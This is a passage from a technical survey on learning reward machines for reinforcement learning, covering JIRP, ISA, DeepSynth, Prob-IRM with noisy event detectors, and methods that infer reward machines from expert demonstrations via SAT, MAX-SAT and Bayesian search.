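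The theorem's episode length is impractically long. For the office grid, with 108 cells and a three-state machine, it is $2^{111}-1$, or about $2.6\times10^{33}$ steps. The exponential factor comes from the worst case of converting the environment into a deterministic automaton that reads labels. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in their office experiments. Much shorter episodes may be enough in a particular environment, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

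The other assumptions matter more in practice. If exploration fades out, the agent may never produce the trace that would expose an error. For example, if the machine wrongly predicts no reward after a second coffee, the agent has a reason to avoid second coffees, so only a random action will reveal the mistake. If a label is wrong, the hypothesis's size is no longer limited, and the search can keep adding states to explain sensor errors.

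Noisy rewards cause the same problem, but the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* still converges. The structure of its machine changes only finitely many times. After that, only the estimated mean rewards change, and they converge to the true means. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proves a similar result for a learner that fits its machine to sequences of environment states, using formulas or formula templates supplied in advance. That result also holds only in the limit and only for finite state spaces.

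Even when all the assumptions hold, the final machine is only guaranteed to be correct on attainable label sequences, meaning those the environment can produce. In a typical run of the driving task below, JIRP's final machine differed from the true one but was equivalent to it on all attainable sequences.

### The first experiments with JIRP

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP in 2019 on a driving task and on four tasks each in an office grid and a Minecraft-like grid. In the driving task, the car earned a reward for reaching its destination without breaking right-of-way rules. It had to stop for exactly one time step at each intersection on an ordinary road, and never on a priority road. The researchers compared JIRP with hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a task into subtasks, and with Q-learning with one extra bit of memory per event. Each result averages ten runs.

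| Scenario | Steps per episode | JIRP reached the best policy within | Result for both alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 | 100,000 steps | Almost no reward after up to 2 million steps |
| Office | 1,000 | 150,000 steps | 60% of the best reward after 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-like grid | 400 | 400,000 steps | 50% of the best reward after 600,000 steps |

The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 50% for the Minecraft-like grid. The extra bits record only whether an event has ever happened. In the driving task, the bit for stopping stays on after the first stop, so it cannot show whether the car has already stopped at the current intersection.

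These experiments used the fast merging algorithm instead of an exact search, so the convergence theorem does not apply to them. They show that the loop can work on small tasks with perfect event detectors, but provide little evidence about larger tasks.

### Predicting observations instead of rewards

JIRP refits its machine only when the machine mispredicts a reward. In the cookie hunt, where the agent sees only the room it is in, a one-state machine already predicts every reward. JIRP therefore never refits this machine, and the agent lacks the memory it needs to search the rooms efficiently.

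Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for a machine that predicts what the agent will observe next. In their formal definition, a machine is perfect if every trace that any policy can generate satisfies

$$\Pr(o_{t+1},r_t\mid o_0,a_0,\ldots,o_t,a_t)=\Pr(o_{t+1},r_t\mid o_t,u_t,a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $u_t$ the machine state at time $t$. An optimal policy that uses only the current observation and the state of a perfect machine is also optimal among policies that use the whole history.

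A perfect machine exists if the agent has suitable event detectors and can reach only finitely many belief states (probability distributions over the hidden state of the world). The cookie hunt meets this condition, since the agent can hold only four beliefs about the cookie.

Fitting a full predictive model for each candidate machine would be expensive, especially if the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead score machines on which labels they allow to come next. Let $N_{u,\ell}$ be the set of labels that followed label $\ell$ in the data while the machine was in state $u$. The learner minimizes

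$$\sum_i\sum_t\log\big|N_{u_{i,t},\,\ell_{i,t}}\big|$$

over all traces $i$ and times $t$, subject to a maximum number of machine states. Without this limit, the learner could lower the cost by giving almost every history its own state.

When the agent is in the hallway of the cookie hunt, a one-state machine allows six next labels: the hallway again, the button room, and the blue or green room, each with or without a cookie. The penalty for each hallway step is $\log 6\approx1.79$. If the machine's state records that the cookie is in the green room, the agent can no longer find a cookie in the blue room or an empty green room. Four labels remain, and the penalty falls to $\log 4\approx1.39$. The objective therefore favours recording where the cookie is, although this doesn't change any predicted reward.

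The learning loop begins with 200,000 random steps and fits a first machine to them. It searches for a new machine whenever a label appears that is not in the current set $N_{u,\ell}$, and switches only if the new machine has a lower objective value. After a switch, it relearns the policy from scratch. The objective doesn't determine the machine's rewards, so the loop sets them to average rewards from the traces.

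*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, presented an earlier version of the method. It found machines by tabu search, which repeatedly changes one transition and avoids returning to recent machines. The later study compared four search methods on 120 problems. Ordinary local search with random restarts found the best machine, or tied for it, on 85 problems, while tabu search did so on 28. Exact solvers did well on small records but fell behind on large ones.

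In the cookie hunt, agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy. They came close to one in a second task, in which a symbol in one room showed where to go. In a third task, which required finding two keys, the results depended more on how the agent used the machine to learn its policy. Four deep reinforcement learning methods, three with recurrent memory and one that received the last ten observations, beat random behaviour but made little progress on any of the tasks.

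The objective can still leave out memory the task needs, because it depends only on which labels are possible and not on how likely they are. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe an environment in which an invisible force usually pulls the agent down, and a button switches the force off. Pressing the button makes a cookie much easier to reach but doesn't make any new label possible. The learner may therefore fail to remember whether the force is on.

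### Subgoal automata and DeepSynth

ISA, the method Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) describe in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, infers an automaton using how each episode ended as evidence, in place of numerical rewards. A trace that reaches the goal must end in the automaton's accepting state, a failed trace in its rejecting state, and an unfinished trace in neither.

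The transitions of these automata carry logical formulas such as "coffee and no broken decoration", so the learner doesn't need a separate entry for each possible label. ISA learns the automaton with ILASP, a program that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples. ISA refits the automaton only when it misclassifies a trace, and always returns one with the fewest possible states. To save time, ISA skips automata that differ only in the names of their states. In grid worlds and a continuous environment, agents earned about as much reward as agents with handwritten automata.

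Both JIRP and ISA need the agent to reach an informative outcome fairly often. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) addresses tasks where this almost never happens. Its main example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player earns nothing until they have climbed down a ladder, jumped onto a rope, climbed down another ladder, jumped over a skull and collected the key. Every reward before the key is zero, so a one-state machine is consistent with all of them.

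DeepSynth instead builds its automaton from the order in which the exploring agent encounters objects on the screen. It uses SAT search to find the smallest automaton. To handle long traces, it cuts them into overlapping segments of length $w$ and processes each distinct segment once. The traces show only what happened, so an automaton that allows everything would also fit them. DeepSynth therefore rules out any automaton that accepts a sequence of length $l$ missing from the traces. Increasing $l$ makes the automaton follow the traces more closely and generalize less.

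The automaton then guides the agent towards objects and combinations it has not yet explored. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that this reduced training iterations by two orders of magnitude compared with existing approaches. The method needs an image-segmentation program that can pick out the relevant objects. Its automaton also describes the order in which objects appear during exploration, so it may include distinctions unrelated to the reward.

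### Joint learning with unreliable event detectors

With noisy detectors, a trace may contradict the machine only because of a sensor error. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) proposed Prob-IRM for this case in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*. That version stored its values in a table, so it had to round its probabilities. In October 2026, Parać and colleagues published a version that uses neural networks and also works in continuous environments. It assumes that each event's probability depends only on that event's own sensor, and that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

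Prob-IRM first converts sensor readings into event probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not the agent is at a coffee machine, and two of the 108 cells have coffee machines. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent is really at a coffee machine is

$$\frac{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}+0.01\times\frac{106}{108}}\approx0.65.$$

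The probability is so low because most cells have no coffee machine, which gives false alarms many more chances to occur.

The agent then keeps a probability for every machine state instead of a single current state. If $b_t(u)$ is the probability of state $u$ at time $t$, the update is

$$b_{t+1}(u')=\sum_{u,\ell}P(\ell\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,b_t(u)\,\mathbf 1[\delta_u(u,\ell)=u'].$$

After one detection in the example, the agent assigns a probability of about 65% to having coffee and 35% to not having it. Its policy network receives these probabilities together with the environment state. The training reward is also computed from them, as the increase in the probability of the accepting state minus the increase in the probability of the rejecting state. A bonus for moving closer to the accepting state speeds up learning. Because these rewards depend on the current machine, a wrong machine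 trains the agent on the wrong task until the next refit.

### Fitting a machine to traces that may be wrong

To refit the machine, Prob-IRM turns each noisy trace into ten ordinary ones by sampling which events occurred. Each distinct sampled trace becomes an example with a penalty for leaving it unexplained. ILASP minimizes the length of the machine's rules plus the penalties of all unexplained examples. Before scaling, the penalty is

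$$\frac{1}{n_c}\,(k+0.25\,k').$$

Here $k$ is the number of identical sampled traces, so traces that fit the sensor readings well tend to have higher penalties. The divisor $n_c$ is the number of examples with the same outcome (success, failure or unfinished), which prevents common outcomes from outweighing rare ones. The term $k'$ is the number of matching traces generated from the previous machine. Parac and colleagues add these generated traces because a trained agent mostly repeats its best route, and ILASP could otherwise treat rare but correct traces as noise.

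The penalties also change how the search handles the machine's size. JIRP and ISA start with a small machine and add a state when no machine of the current size fits every example. With finite penalties, a small machine is always a valid solution, because it can leave difficult examples unexplained at a penalty. A search that started small would therefore stop too early, so Prob-IRM allows up to ten states from the start and uses the score to choose how many to use.

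The agent decides when to refit by measuring how well the machine predicts how episodes end. If the machine assigned probability $p$ to the actual outcome, the episode's error is the cross-entropy $-\ln p$. For example, two successful episodes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 for the accepting state have errors of 0.11 and 1.61, an average of 0.86. Prob-IRM refits when the average error since the last refit exceeds 0.6, provided a minimum number of episodes has passed. It replaces the old machine only if the new one scores better, and then restarts the policy.

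### How Prob-IRM performed

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, with a correct handwritten machine, and with recurrent PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm with a neural memory. They ran the comparison in the office grid and in WaterWorld, a continuous environment in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. The office results cover five sets of ten random maps, and the WaterWorld results cover five random seeds. A detection was correct with probability 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the task that required both coffee and mail, where both sensors were noisy.

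| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | Solved at every noise level | Good only without noise | Never reliable |
| Deliver coffee and mail | Solved at every noise level | Good only without noise | Failed |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Good only without noise | Failed |
| Touch red, green, blue in order | Solved at every noise level | Good only without noise | Much slower |
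| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | Solved at every noise level | Good only without noise | Slower, but solved |
| Touch red, green, blue, cyan in order | Solved at every noise level | Failed even without noise | No progress |

Prob-IRM usually matched the handwritten machine's final performance but often took longer to reach it, because it had to learn the machine first. The drop at 80% in the A-to-D task came from one particularly difficult seed. Parac and colleagues attribute ISA's failure in the last row to their training setup, which gave ISA all conflicting traces from an iteration at once and made its search time out. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how ISA handles noise.

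The recurrent agent received no bonus for getting closer to the goal, because it had no machine to calculate one from. The missing bonus doesn't explain the gap on coffee delivery, because Prob-IRM reached a similar final result there without it, though more slowly.

In further tests on coffee delivery, with all three relevant sensors noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. Although the handwritten machine was correct, small probabilities of false coffee and office detections added up until the episode ended too early. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly. A machine can therefore help an agent perform well under noise without describing the task accurately. When the sensors were trained classifiers, with average F1 accuracy scores from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail, both methods fell short of the best policy, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse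 than the handwritten machine.

With 80% reliable sensors, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle at four, and did far worse at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful trace with no sensor errors falls exponentially as the task gets longer.

They also tested several design choices:

- Treating every event above a fixed probability as certain worked with a threshold of 0.7 and 80% reliable sensors. With a threshold of 0.9 it rejected every event, so the agent learned nothing.
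- Error thresholds for refitting between 0 and 2 gave similar results, because the score check blocked updates that didn't improve the machine.
- Low total penalties of 100 or 200 produced machines too simple to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably. The default was 3,200, the smallest total at which ILASP consistently found a solution within an hour.
- Without balancing the outcomes, the first machine captured only how to avoid decorations, since random agents fail more often than they succeed.
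- Adding traces from the previous machine made learning substantially faster in the four-colour task.

Refitting took less than 1% of total training time in the two delivery tasks. For the A-to-D task with 80% reliable sensors, it took 27% on average and 75% in the worst run.

### Where Prob-IRM can go wrong

The belief update treats repeated readings as independent evidence, even when the agent hasn't moved. If the agent in the earlier example stays in one cell and keeps getting the same reading, the probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this in their experiments. A recurrent network can correct for the repetition, but the existing approach needs perfect labels during training.

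Like other methods biased toward small machines, Prob-IRM can omit a necessary event if the environment always forces it to happen, as when the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine. Sampled sensor errors can accidentally help by producing traces in which one event appears without the other.

Finite penalties remove ISA's guarantee that refitting eventually stops. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which reaching either A or B counts as success, the penalties total 10, and each transition in the machine adds 6 to the sum the learner minimizes. Ignoring the rarer of the two successes adds at most 5, so it is always preferred to adding a second transition. The learner can therefore switch forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B, even with perfect sensors. Endless switching is unlikely in practice, because although the early switches need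 only about two new traces each, the number grows exponentially in the long run and reaches about 500 million by the hundredth refit. A more practical problem is that, for the same reason, a stable machine can still lack a valid way to complete the task.

### Setting up the loop

JIRP, the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, and Prob-IRM handle the main practical choices differently:

| Method | Start | When it refits | Policy after a refit |
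|---|---|---|---|
| JIRP | Arbitrary machine, no warm-up | After a mispredicted reward, or in batches | Restart, or copy values between equivalent states |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | 200,000 random steps | After an unexpected label | Restart if the machine changed |
| Prob-IRM | Machine that never accepts or rejects, then a minimum number of episodes | When the average error exceeds a threshold | Restart |

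A warm-up should be long enough to include both successes and failures. If random behaviour almost never succeeds, making the warm-up longer won't help much. The agent instead needs intermediate rewards, demonstrations, or guidance towards unexplored events, as in DeepSynth.

With correct labels and noise-free rewards, a single contradiction proves that the machine is wrong, and the only reason to delay a refit is to save computing time. Xu and colleagues refitted at most once every 30 or 100 episodes. Very large batches can be counterproductive, as ISA's timeouts show. With noisy labels, the agent should wait for errors to accumulate over many episodes before refitting. If the agent cannot see everything relevant, unexpected observations should also trigger a refit, even when the machine predicts rewards correctly. An agent that can query the environment can test a machine it doubts directly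 instead of waiting for a contradiction.

Restarting the policy is the safer default, because a machine state may stand for a different part of the history after a refit. Copying values between equivalent states saves work without affecting JIRP's convergence guarantee. But equivalent states must give the same rewards on every possible continuation, so a correction late in the task can also rule out copying for every earlier state that leads to it. The agent should keep taking some random actions after the machine seems to have settled, or it may never encounter the remaining errors.

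## Inferring the machine from demonstrations without rewards

An expert may be able to do a task but unable to write down its reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning handles this case by looking for a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior. Here the reward comes from a machine, and the expert knows the machine's current state. The learner sees only environment states, labels and actions, not the machine state or the reward.

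Behaviour never determines a reward without some assumption about how the expert chooses actions. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, point out that every demonstration is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Leaving out memory doesn't simplify the problem. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, earlier researchers applied memoryless methods to tasks that need memory, and the resulting agents often earned no reward.

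### What behaviour reveals about memory

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, the published version of their paper, infer the memory first and the reward values afterwards. They describe the expert by a prefix tree policy $\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a\mid s,\sigma)$, which gives the probability of each action in environment state $s$ after label sequence $\sigma$. It covers every attainable combination of the two. The expert really acts on the machine state, so

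$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a\mid s,\sigma)=\pi\big(a\mid s,\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)\big),$$

where $\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)$ is the machine state after reading all of $\sigma$.

If two label sequences end in the same machine state, the right-hand side is the same for both, so the expert must act the same way after either one when in the same environment state. If the expert acts differently, the sequences must have led to different machine states, and the pair is called a negative example. As with reward traces, the lemma works in one direction only, because the expert may also act the same way after sequences that led to different machine states.

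At cell (4, 6), the coffee expert moves left before getting the coffee and down afterward, which gives one negative example. This method also reads the starting cell's label, so the two histories are "–" and "–, coffee, –", with a dash for an empty label. The rewards from the same episode would stay at 0 until the agent reached the office, so here the demonstration reveals the memory earlier than the rewards do.

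### Turning behaviour into constraints

The learner then gives the negative examples to a SAT solver, with an encoding much like the one for reward traces. The variable $b_{ikj}$ is true if label $k$ takes machine state $i$ to machine state $j$. The matrix $B_k$ collects these variables for one label. The solver has to satisfy these constraints:

- **Deterministic and fully specified.** Every row of every $B_k$ contains exactly one 1, so each label leads from each state to exactly one next state.
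- **Negative examples.** If $\sigma=k_1\cdots k_l$ and $\sigma'=k'_1\cdots k'_m$ form a negative example, then

$$(B_{k_l}^{\top}\cdots B_{k_1}^{\top}e_1)\wedge(B_{k'_m}^{\top}\cdots B_{k'_1}^{\top}e_1)=0.$$

- **Non-stuttering (optional).** If $b_{ikj}$ is true, then $b_{jkj}$ is true too. A label that leads into a state cannot lead out of it, so immediate repeats of a label have no effect.

The vector $e_1$ has a 1 in its first entry and marks the start state. Each bracket is a vector with a single 1 at the machine state that the sequence reaches, and the constraint requires the two 1s to be in different places. As before, the search adds machine states until the solver finds a solution.

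The coffee example is small enough to check by hand. With two machine states and the labels "–" and "coffee", there are 16 possible transition tables. The single negative example above rules out all but four. The non-stuttering constraint leaves only one, in which the empty label changes nothing and "coffee" moves the machine permanently to its second state.

The method therefore relies heavily on non-stuttering, which is an assumption about the task. It would be wrong for the driving task from the JIRP experiments, where the car has to stop for exactly one time step. When the assumption holds, it also makes the problem much smaller, because the learner can drop negative examples that differ only by repeated labels. In a patrol task, this reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264.

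Shehab and colleagues prove that a prefix tree policy of sufficient finite depth yields a machine whose optimal behaviour in that environment matches the true machine's.

### Recovering the reward values

The solver's answer describes when the machine changes state, but it contains no rewards. To find them, Shehab and colleagues assume that the expert maximizes

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\lambda\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,u_t))\big)\Big],$$

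where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of the expert's action probabilities and $\lambda>0$ sets its weight. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. Such an expert prefers better actions but takes every action sometimes. The best policy for this objective satisfies

$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s,u)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[\delta_r(u,L(s'))+\gamma V(s',u')\big]-V(s,u),$$

where $V(s,u)$ is the value of a pair of states, including future entropy, and $u'$ is the next machine state.

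The policy and the transition probabilities are known, so these are linear equations in the values $V$ and the rewards $\delta_r$. The office grid has 216 pairs of states and four actions, which gives 864 equations. The unknowns are 216 values and 18 rewards, one for each combination of the two working machine states and nine labels. If the reward could differ for every pair of states and every action, some set of rewards would satisfy the equations for any choice of $V$. Requiring the reward to depend only on the machine state and the label removes much of this freedom.

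Only this second stage needs an optimal expert and known transition probabilities. The first stage needs an expert whose action probabilities depend only on the environment state and the machine state. The expert can be clumsy, as long as they are consistently so. An expert who tires or improves during the recording is a problem, because their behaviour then changes for reasons the labels may not capture.

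Optimality helps the first stage indirectly. An expert who maximizes the objective above gives every action some probability, and so will eventually produce every attainable history. If the expert always took one best route, the demonstrations would leave most of the prefix tree policy unrecorded.

### How many visits a distinction needs

With a finite set of demonstrations, the learner estimates each action probability as the share of visits to $(s,\sigma)$ on which the expert took that action. Two such estimates almost always differ a little by chance, so treating every difference as a negative example would fill the record with false ones.

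Shehab and colleagues therefore use a confidence test based on the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 2. After $n$ visits, the probability that an estimate is more than $\epsilon$ away from the true policy is at most

$$\delta=(2^{|A|}-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. They set $\epsilon$ to half the distance between the two estimated policies. If the two true policies were identical, at least one of the estimates would have to be off by $\epsilon$ or more, which happens with probability at most $\delta_1+\delta_2$. The learner accepts the pair as a negative example if $\delta_1+\delta_2\leq\alpha$ in some environment state, for a threshold $\alpha$ that the user chooses.

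Suppose that the expert goes left 75% of the time and down 25% of the time after one history, and the reverse after another. The distance is 1, so $\epsilon=0.5$. With four actions, $\alpha=0.001$ and equally many visits after each history, the condition is

$$2\cdot14\cdot e^{-n/8}\leq0.001,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\geq8\ln 28{,}000\approx81.9.$$

The learner needs about 82 visits to that environment state after each of the two histories. If the split is 60/40 against 40/60, the distance is 0.4 and the requirement rises to about 512. More actions also raise it:

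| Behaviour after the two histories | Distance | Visits needed with 4 actions | Visits needed with 25 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left / always down | 2 | 21 | 50 |
| Left 75% / left 25%, otherwise down | 1 | 82 | 200 |
| Left 60% / left 40%, otherwise down | 0.4 | 512 | 1,247 |

Long histories rarely recur exactly, so these numbers are harder to reach than they seem. If the machine is non-stuttering, histories that differ only by immediate repeats end in the same machine state, so the learner can safely pool their visits.

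A simulated block-stacking task shows how the ambiguity shrinks with more data. The robot had to put three blocks into three configurations in order. The environment had 60 states and nine actions, each demonstration lasted 20 steps, and $\alpha$ was 0.05.

| Demonstrations | Negative examples | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 |
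| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 |

The last two machines are the true machine with its states numbered in two ways. The four machines at 5,000 demonstrations also included two numberings of another machine, which differed from the true one in a single transition. Ruling out this other machine took more than 100,000 demonstrations.

### Why MAX-SAT replaces SAT

The threshold $\alpha$ limits the risk of error in one comparison, but the learner compares many pairs of histories in many environment states, so some of its negative examples are likely to be false. A single false example, like a wrong label in a reward trace, can force an unnecessary machine state or leave no solution within the size limit.

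Shehab and colleagues therefore switch to weighted MAX-SAT. The machine must still be deterministic, fully specified and non-stuttering, but the solver only has to satisfy as many negative examples as possible. This works well when true distinctions produce many more negative examples than errors do. In the coffee task, for instance, any history without coffee can be paired with any history that includes it to form a negative example.

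The change has two drawbacks. As in Prob-IRM, even a machine that is too small now counts as a solution, so the user has to choose the number of states. The solver may also drop a true distinction that appears in only a few negative examples if that lets it satisfy more of the false ones.

### The robot arm

The robot-arm experiment shows why this tolerance matters. A simulated two-joint arm had to touch blue, yellow and red targets in that order. Shehab and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the expert to move towards the active target, which changed as soon as the arm reached it. They used no reward machine in training, so the experiment tests the first stage without relying on the optimality assumption.

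Each joint of the arm had five torque levels, for 25 actions in total, and dividing the arm's positions and velocities into bins gave about 17.4 million environment states. The data were 1 million trajectories of 160 steps each, an average of only nine visits per environment state. Separating those visits by history left even fewer for each combination, so only the most visited states could pass the test.

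| Threshold $\alpha$ | Negative examples | Share that were false | MAX-SAT solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,472 | 1.90% | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1,193 | 1.67% | 4 |
| 0.00001 | 882 | 1.36% | 4 |

The third column, which the paper calls a false-positive rate, is the share of accepted examples that were wrong. With all the negative examples as hard constraints, the SAT solver found no solutions. MAX-SAT found four, which are two different machines, each numbered in two ways. Using the true machine to remove the false examples gave the same two machines. The true machine satisfies every correct negative example, so it should be one of the two, but even a million trajectories weren't enough to distinguish it from the other.

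Lowering $\alpha$ a hundredfold reduced the number of false examples only from about 28 to 12. If sampling noise alone had caused them, the number should have fallen much further. A stricter threshold is therefore probably not enough to make plain SAT safe on data like these.

### Mice in a maze

Shehab and colleagues also used recordings of real mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. They took 200 trajectories of 22 steps each from mice with restricted access to water. At every step a mouse could stay, turn left, turn right or reverse. They labeled the water port "water" and the starting point "home", and gave every other location the same third label. With $\alpha=0.001$ and at most two machine states, the method found a single machine, in which the mice first head for the water and then explore or return home.

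With one negative example, the machine needs at least two states, and the size limit allows no more than two. So the finding that the mice have two phases follows from the limit and a single detected change in behaviour. The data determine only which labels cause the switch. With three labels, there are 27 non-stuttering two-state machines, and only 19 of them can leave the first state.

The setup also cannot represent a third phase, or a mouse that needs several drinks. It cannot represent a change that comes with time alone, because almost every location has the same label and repeats have no effect. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes mice from the same maze as switching between a "thirsty" and a "tired" intention. That matches the two-state machine, but it is weak evidence that there are exactly two phases, because the 2023 analysis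 also used two intentions.

The recovered rewards explain little of the behaviour. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, mainly because the mice never visited most states of the product MDP. The reward step takes the logarithms of these probabilities, so the researchers raised every probability to at least 0.05. The policy implied by the recovered rewards was at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's policy, compared with 2.97 for random actions. For one of the machines found with a limit of three states, the distance was slightly larger, at 2.71.

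### Scoring whole machines

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia score complete machines instead of testing each pair of histories separately. They assume the number of machine states $n$ and the finite set $\Gamma$ of possible rewards are known. With $m$ labels, a machine is a table of $nm$ transitions and a table of $nm$ rewards. Three machine states, four labels and two possible rewards give $6^{12}$ machines, or about 2.2 billion.

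Their expert chooses actions according to

$$P(a\mid s,\sigma,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,u,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_R(s,u,a')}},$$

where $u$ is the state that machine $R$ reaches after $\sigma$, and $Q_R$ is the best expected return after action $a$ in the product MDP. A larger $\beta$ means a more nearly optimal expert. The posterior probability of a machine is proportional to its prior probability times the product of these terms over all recorded steps.

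A single action can provide a lot of information this way. Suppose one candidate machine rewards any visit to the office and another requires coffee first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first machine makes going down from (4, 6) worth 0.9 and going left worth 0.73. At $\beta=50$, the value Topper and colleagues use, an expert following this machine would go left about 5,000 times less often than down. An expert who needs coffee almost always goes left. A single step to the left is therefore about 5,000 times more likely under the coffee machine. The confidence test, by comparison, needs at least 21 visits after each history.

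The extra information comes from assuming that the learner knows how the environment works and how reliable the expert is. If the expert stepped left by mistake, the same factor of 5,000 favours the wrong machine.

### Searching with a prior

Topper and colleagues search for the best machine with a modified form of simulated annealing. The search starts from a random machine $R_1$ and repeatedly proposes a changed version $R_2$. Changing one table entry at a time left it stuck, so each entry changes with some probability, which starts at 0.5 and falls until only one or two entries change per step. The search accepts $R_2$ with probability

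$$\min\left(1,\;\left(\frac{P(D\mid R_2)}{P(D\mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T_i}\frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right),$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $T_i$ is a temperature that falls over time. At high temperatures the search often accepts worse machines, which helps it escape local optima. Standard annealing would raise the prior ratio to the power $1/T_i$ as well. Topper and colleagues leave it out of the exponent because the likelihood ratios are so extreme that the prior would otherwise have no influence.

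Under the prior, each transition leaves the machine state unchanged with probability 3/5 and gives no reward with probability 3/4. With three machine states and two possible rewards, moving to a given other state is therefore a third as probable as staying, and a nonzero reward is a third as probable as none. Like Hyde and Santos's preference for few triggers, this favours machines in which most labels do nothing.

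The final choice between machines also uses a temperature, which was 300 in the coffee task. The demonstrations in that task contained up to 10,000 steps, but the temperature reduced their weight relative to the prior to that of about 33 steps in an ordinary posterior. The chosen machine is therefore not necessarily the most probable one under the stated model of the expert.

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three grid worlds, keeping the best result of three runs for each:

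| Task | Machine states | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward | Error in the learned machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, but not while wet | 3 | 1,000 of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | Rewards recharging while wet |
| Deliver coffee | 3 | 100 of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 | None |
| Deliver weak or strong coffee | 4 | 300 of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 | One wrong transition |

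The agents could beat the experts because the experts were noisy, while the agents fully optimized the rewards they had inferred. In the third task, the method correctly learned that strong coffee is worth 2 and weak coffee 1. The recharge result shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee a correct machine. The expert rarely got wet, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about the rule for getting wet, and the best route avoided the water.

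### Tasks that an agent either completes or fails

If a task has only two outcomes, it can be described by the set of traces that complete it. Such a set is called a specification. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, score a specification by how much more often the expert satisfies it than a random agent would. Let $p$ be the share of demonstrations that satisfy it and $q$ the probability that random actions do. With $N$ demonstrations, the posterior is approximately proportional to

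$$\exp\left(N\left[p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]\right)$$

if $p\geq q$, and zero otherwise. This formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the least committed distribution over traces that matches the expert's success rate.

A specification that five demonstrations all satisfy scores $100^5$, or 10 billion, if random actions satisfy it 1% of the time, but only $2^5=32$ if they satisfy it half the time. The formula therefore gives narrower specifications higher scores. The highest score would go to a specification that accepts only the demonstrated traces, so the set of candidates must exclude it.

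In their experiment, the robot already knew that it should recharge and avoid lava. It had to learn from five demonstrations not to recharge while wet, which requires remembering whether it has dried off since touching water. The researchers considered 930 candidates built from a small grammar of logical formulas. The search found the correct rule in about 95 seconds and computed $q$ for only 172 candidates, because among nested specifications that accept the same demonstrations, the narrowest always scores best. Topper and colleagues estimate that comparing all pairs of candidates, as this method requires, would take weeks or months in their much larger space of reward machines.

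### Experts who cannot foresee accidents

The formula has a flaw if the environment is random, because it lets the predicted expert act as if it knew future accidents. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replace it with maximum causal entropy, under which each action can depend only on the past. They compute the expert's policy backwards from the end of the episode:

$$Q(a,\xi)=\mathbb E\big[V(\xi')\mid\xi,a\big],\qquad V(\xi)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(a,\xi)},\qquad \pi(a\mid\xi)=e^{Q(a,\xi)-V(\xi)}.$$

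Here $\xi$ is the history so far, and $\xi'$ extends it by the action and the next environment state. At the end of the episode, $V$ equals $\theta$ if the history satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. The learner adjusts $\theta$ until the predicted expert satisfies the specification as often as the demonstrations do.

The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With four actions, two possible outcomes per action and ten steps, there are $8^{10}$ (about 1.1 billion). The algorithm uses a binary decision diagram to avoid listing them all. The diagram merges histories with identical futures and skips choices that make no difference, and it grows only linearly with the length of the episode. In the experiment below, every diagram had fewer than 2,000 nodes and took at most two seconds to build.

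The researchers gave the algorithm six unlabelled demonstrations of the recharge task. In one of them the agent kept slipping and ran out of time. The table gives the log-likelihood of each specification compared with random behaviour:

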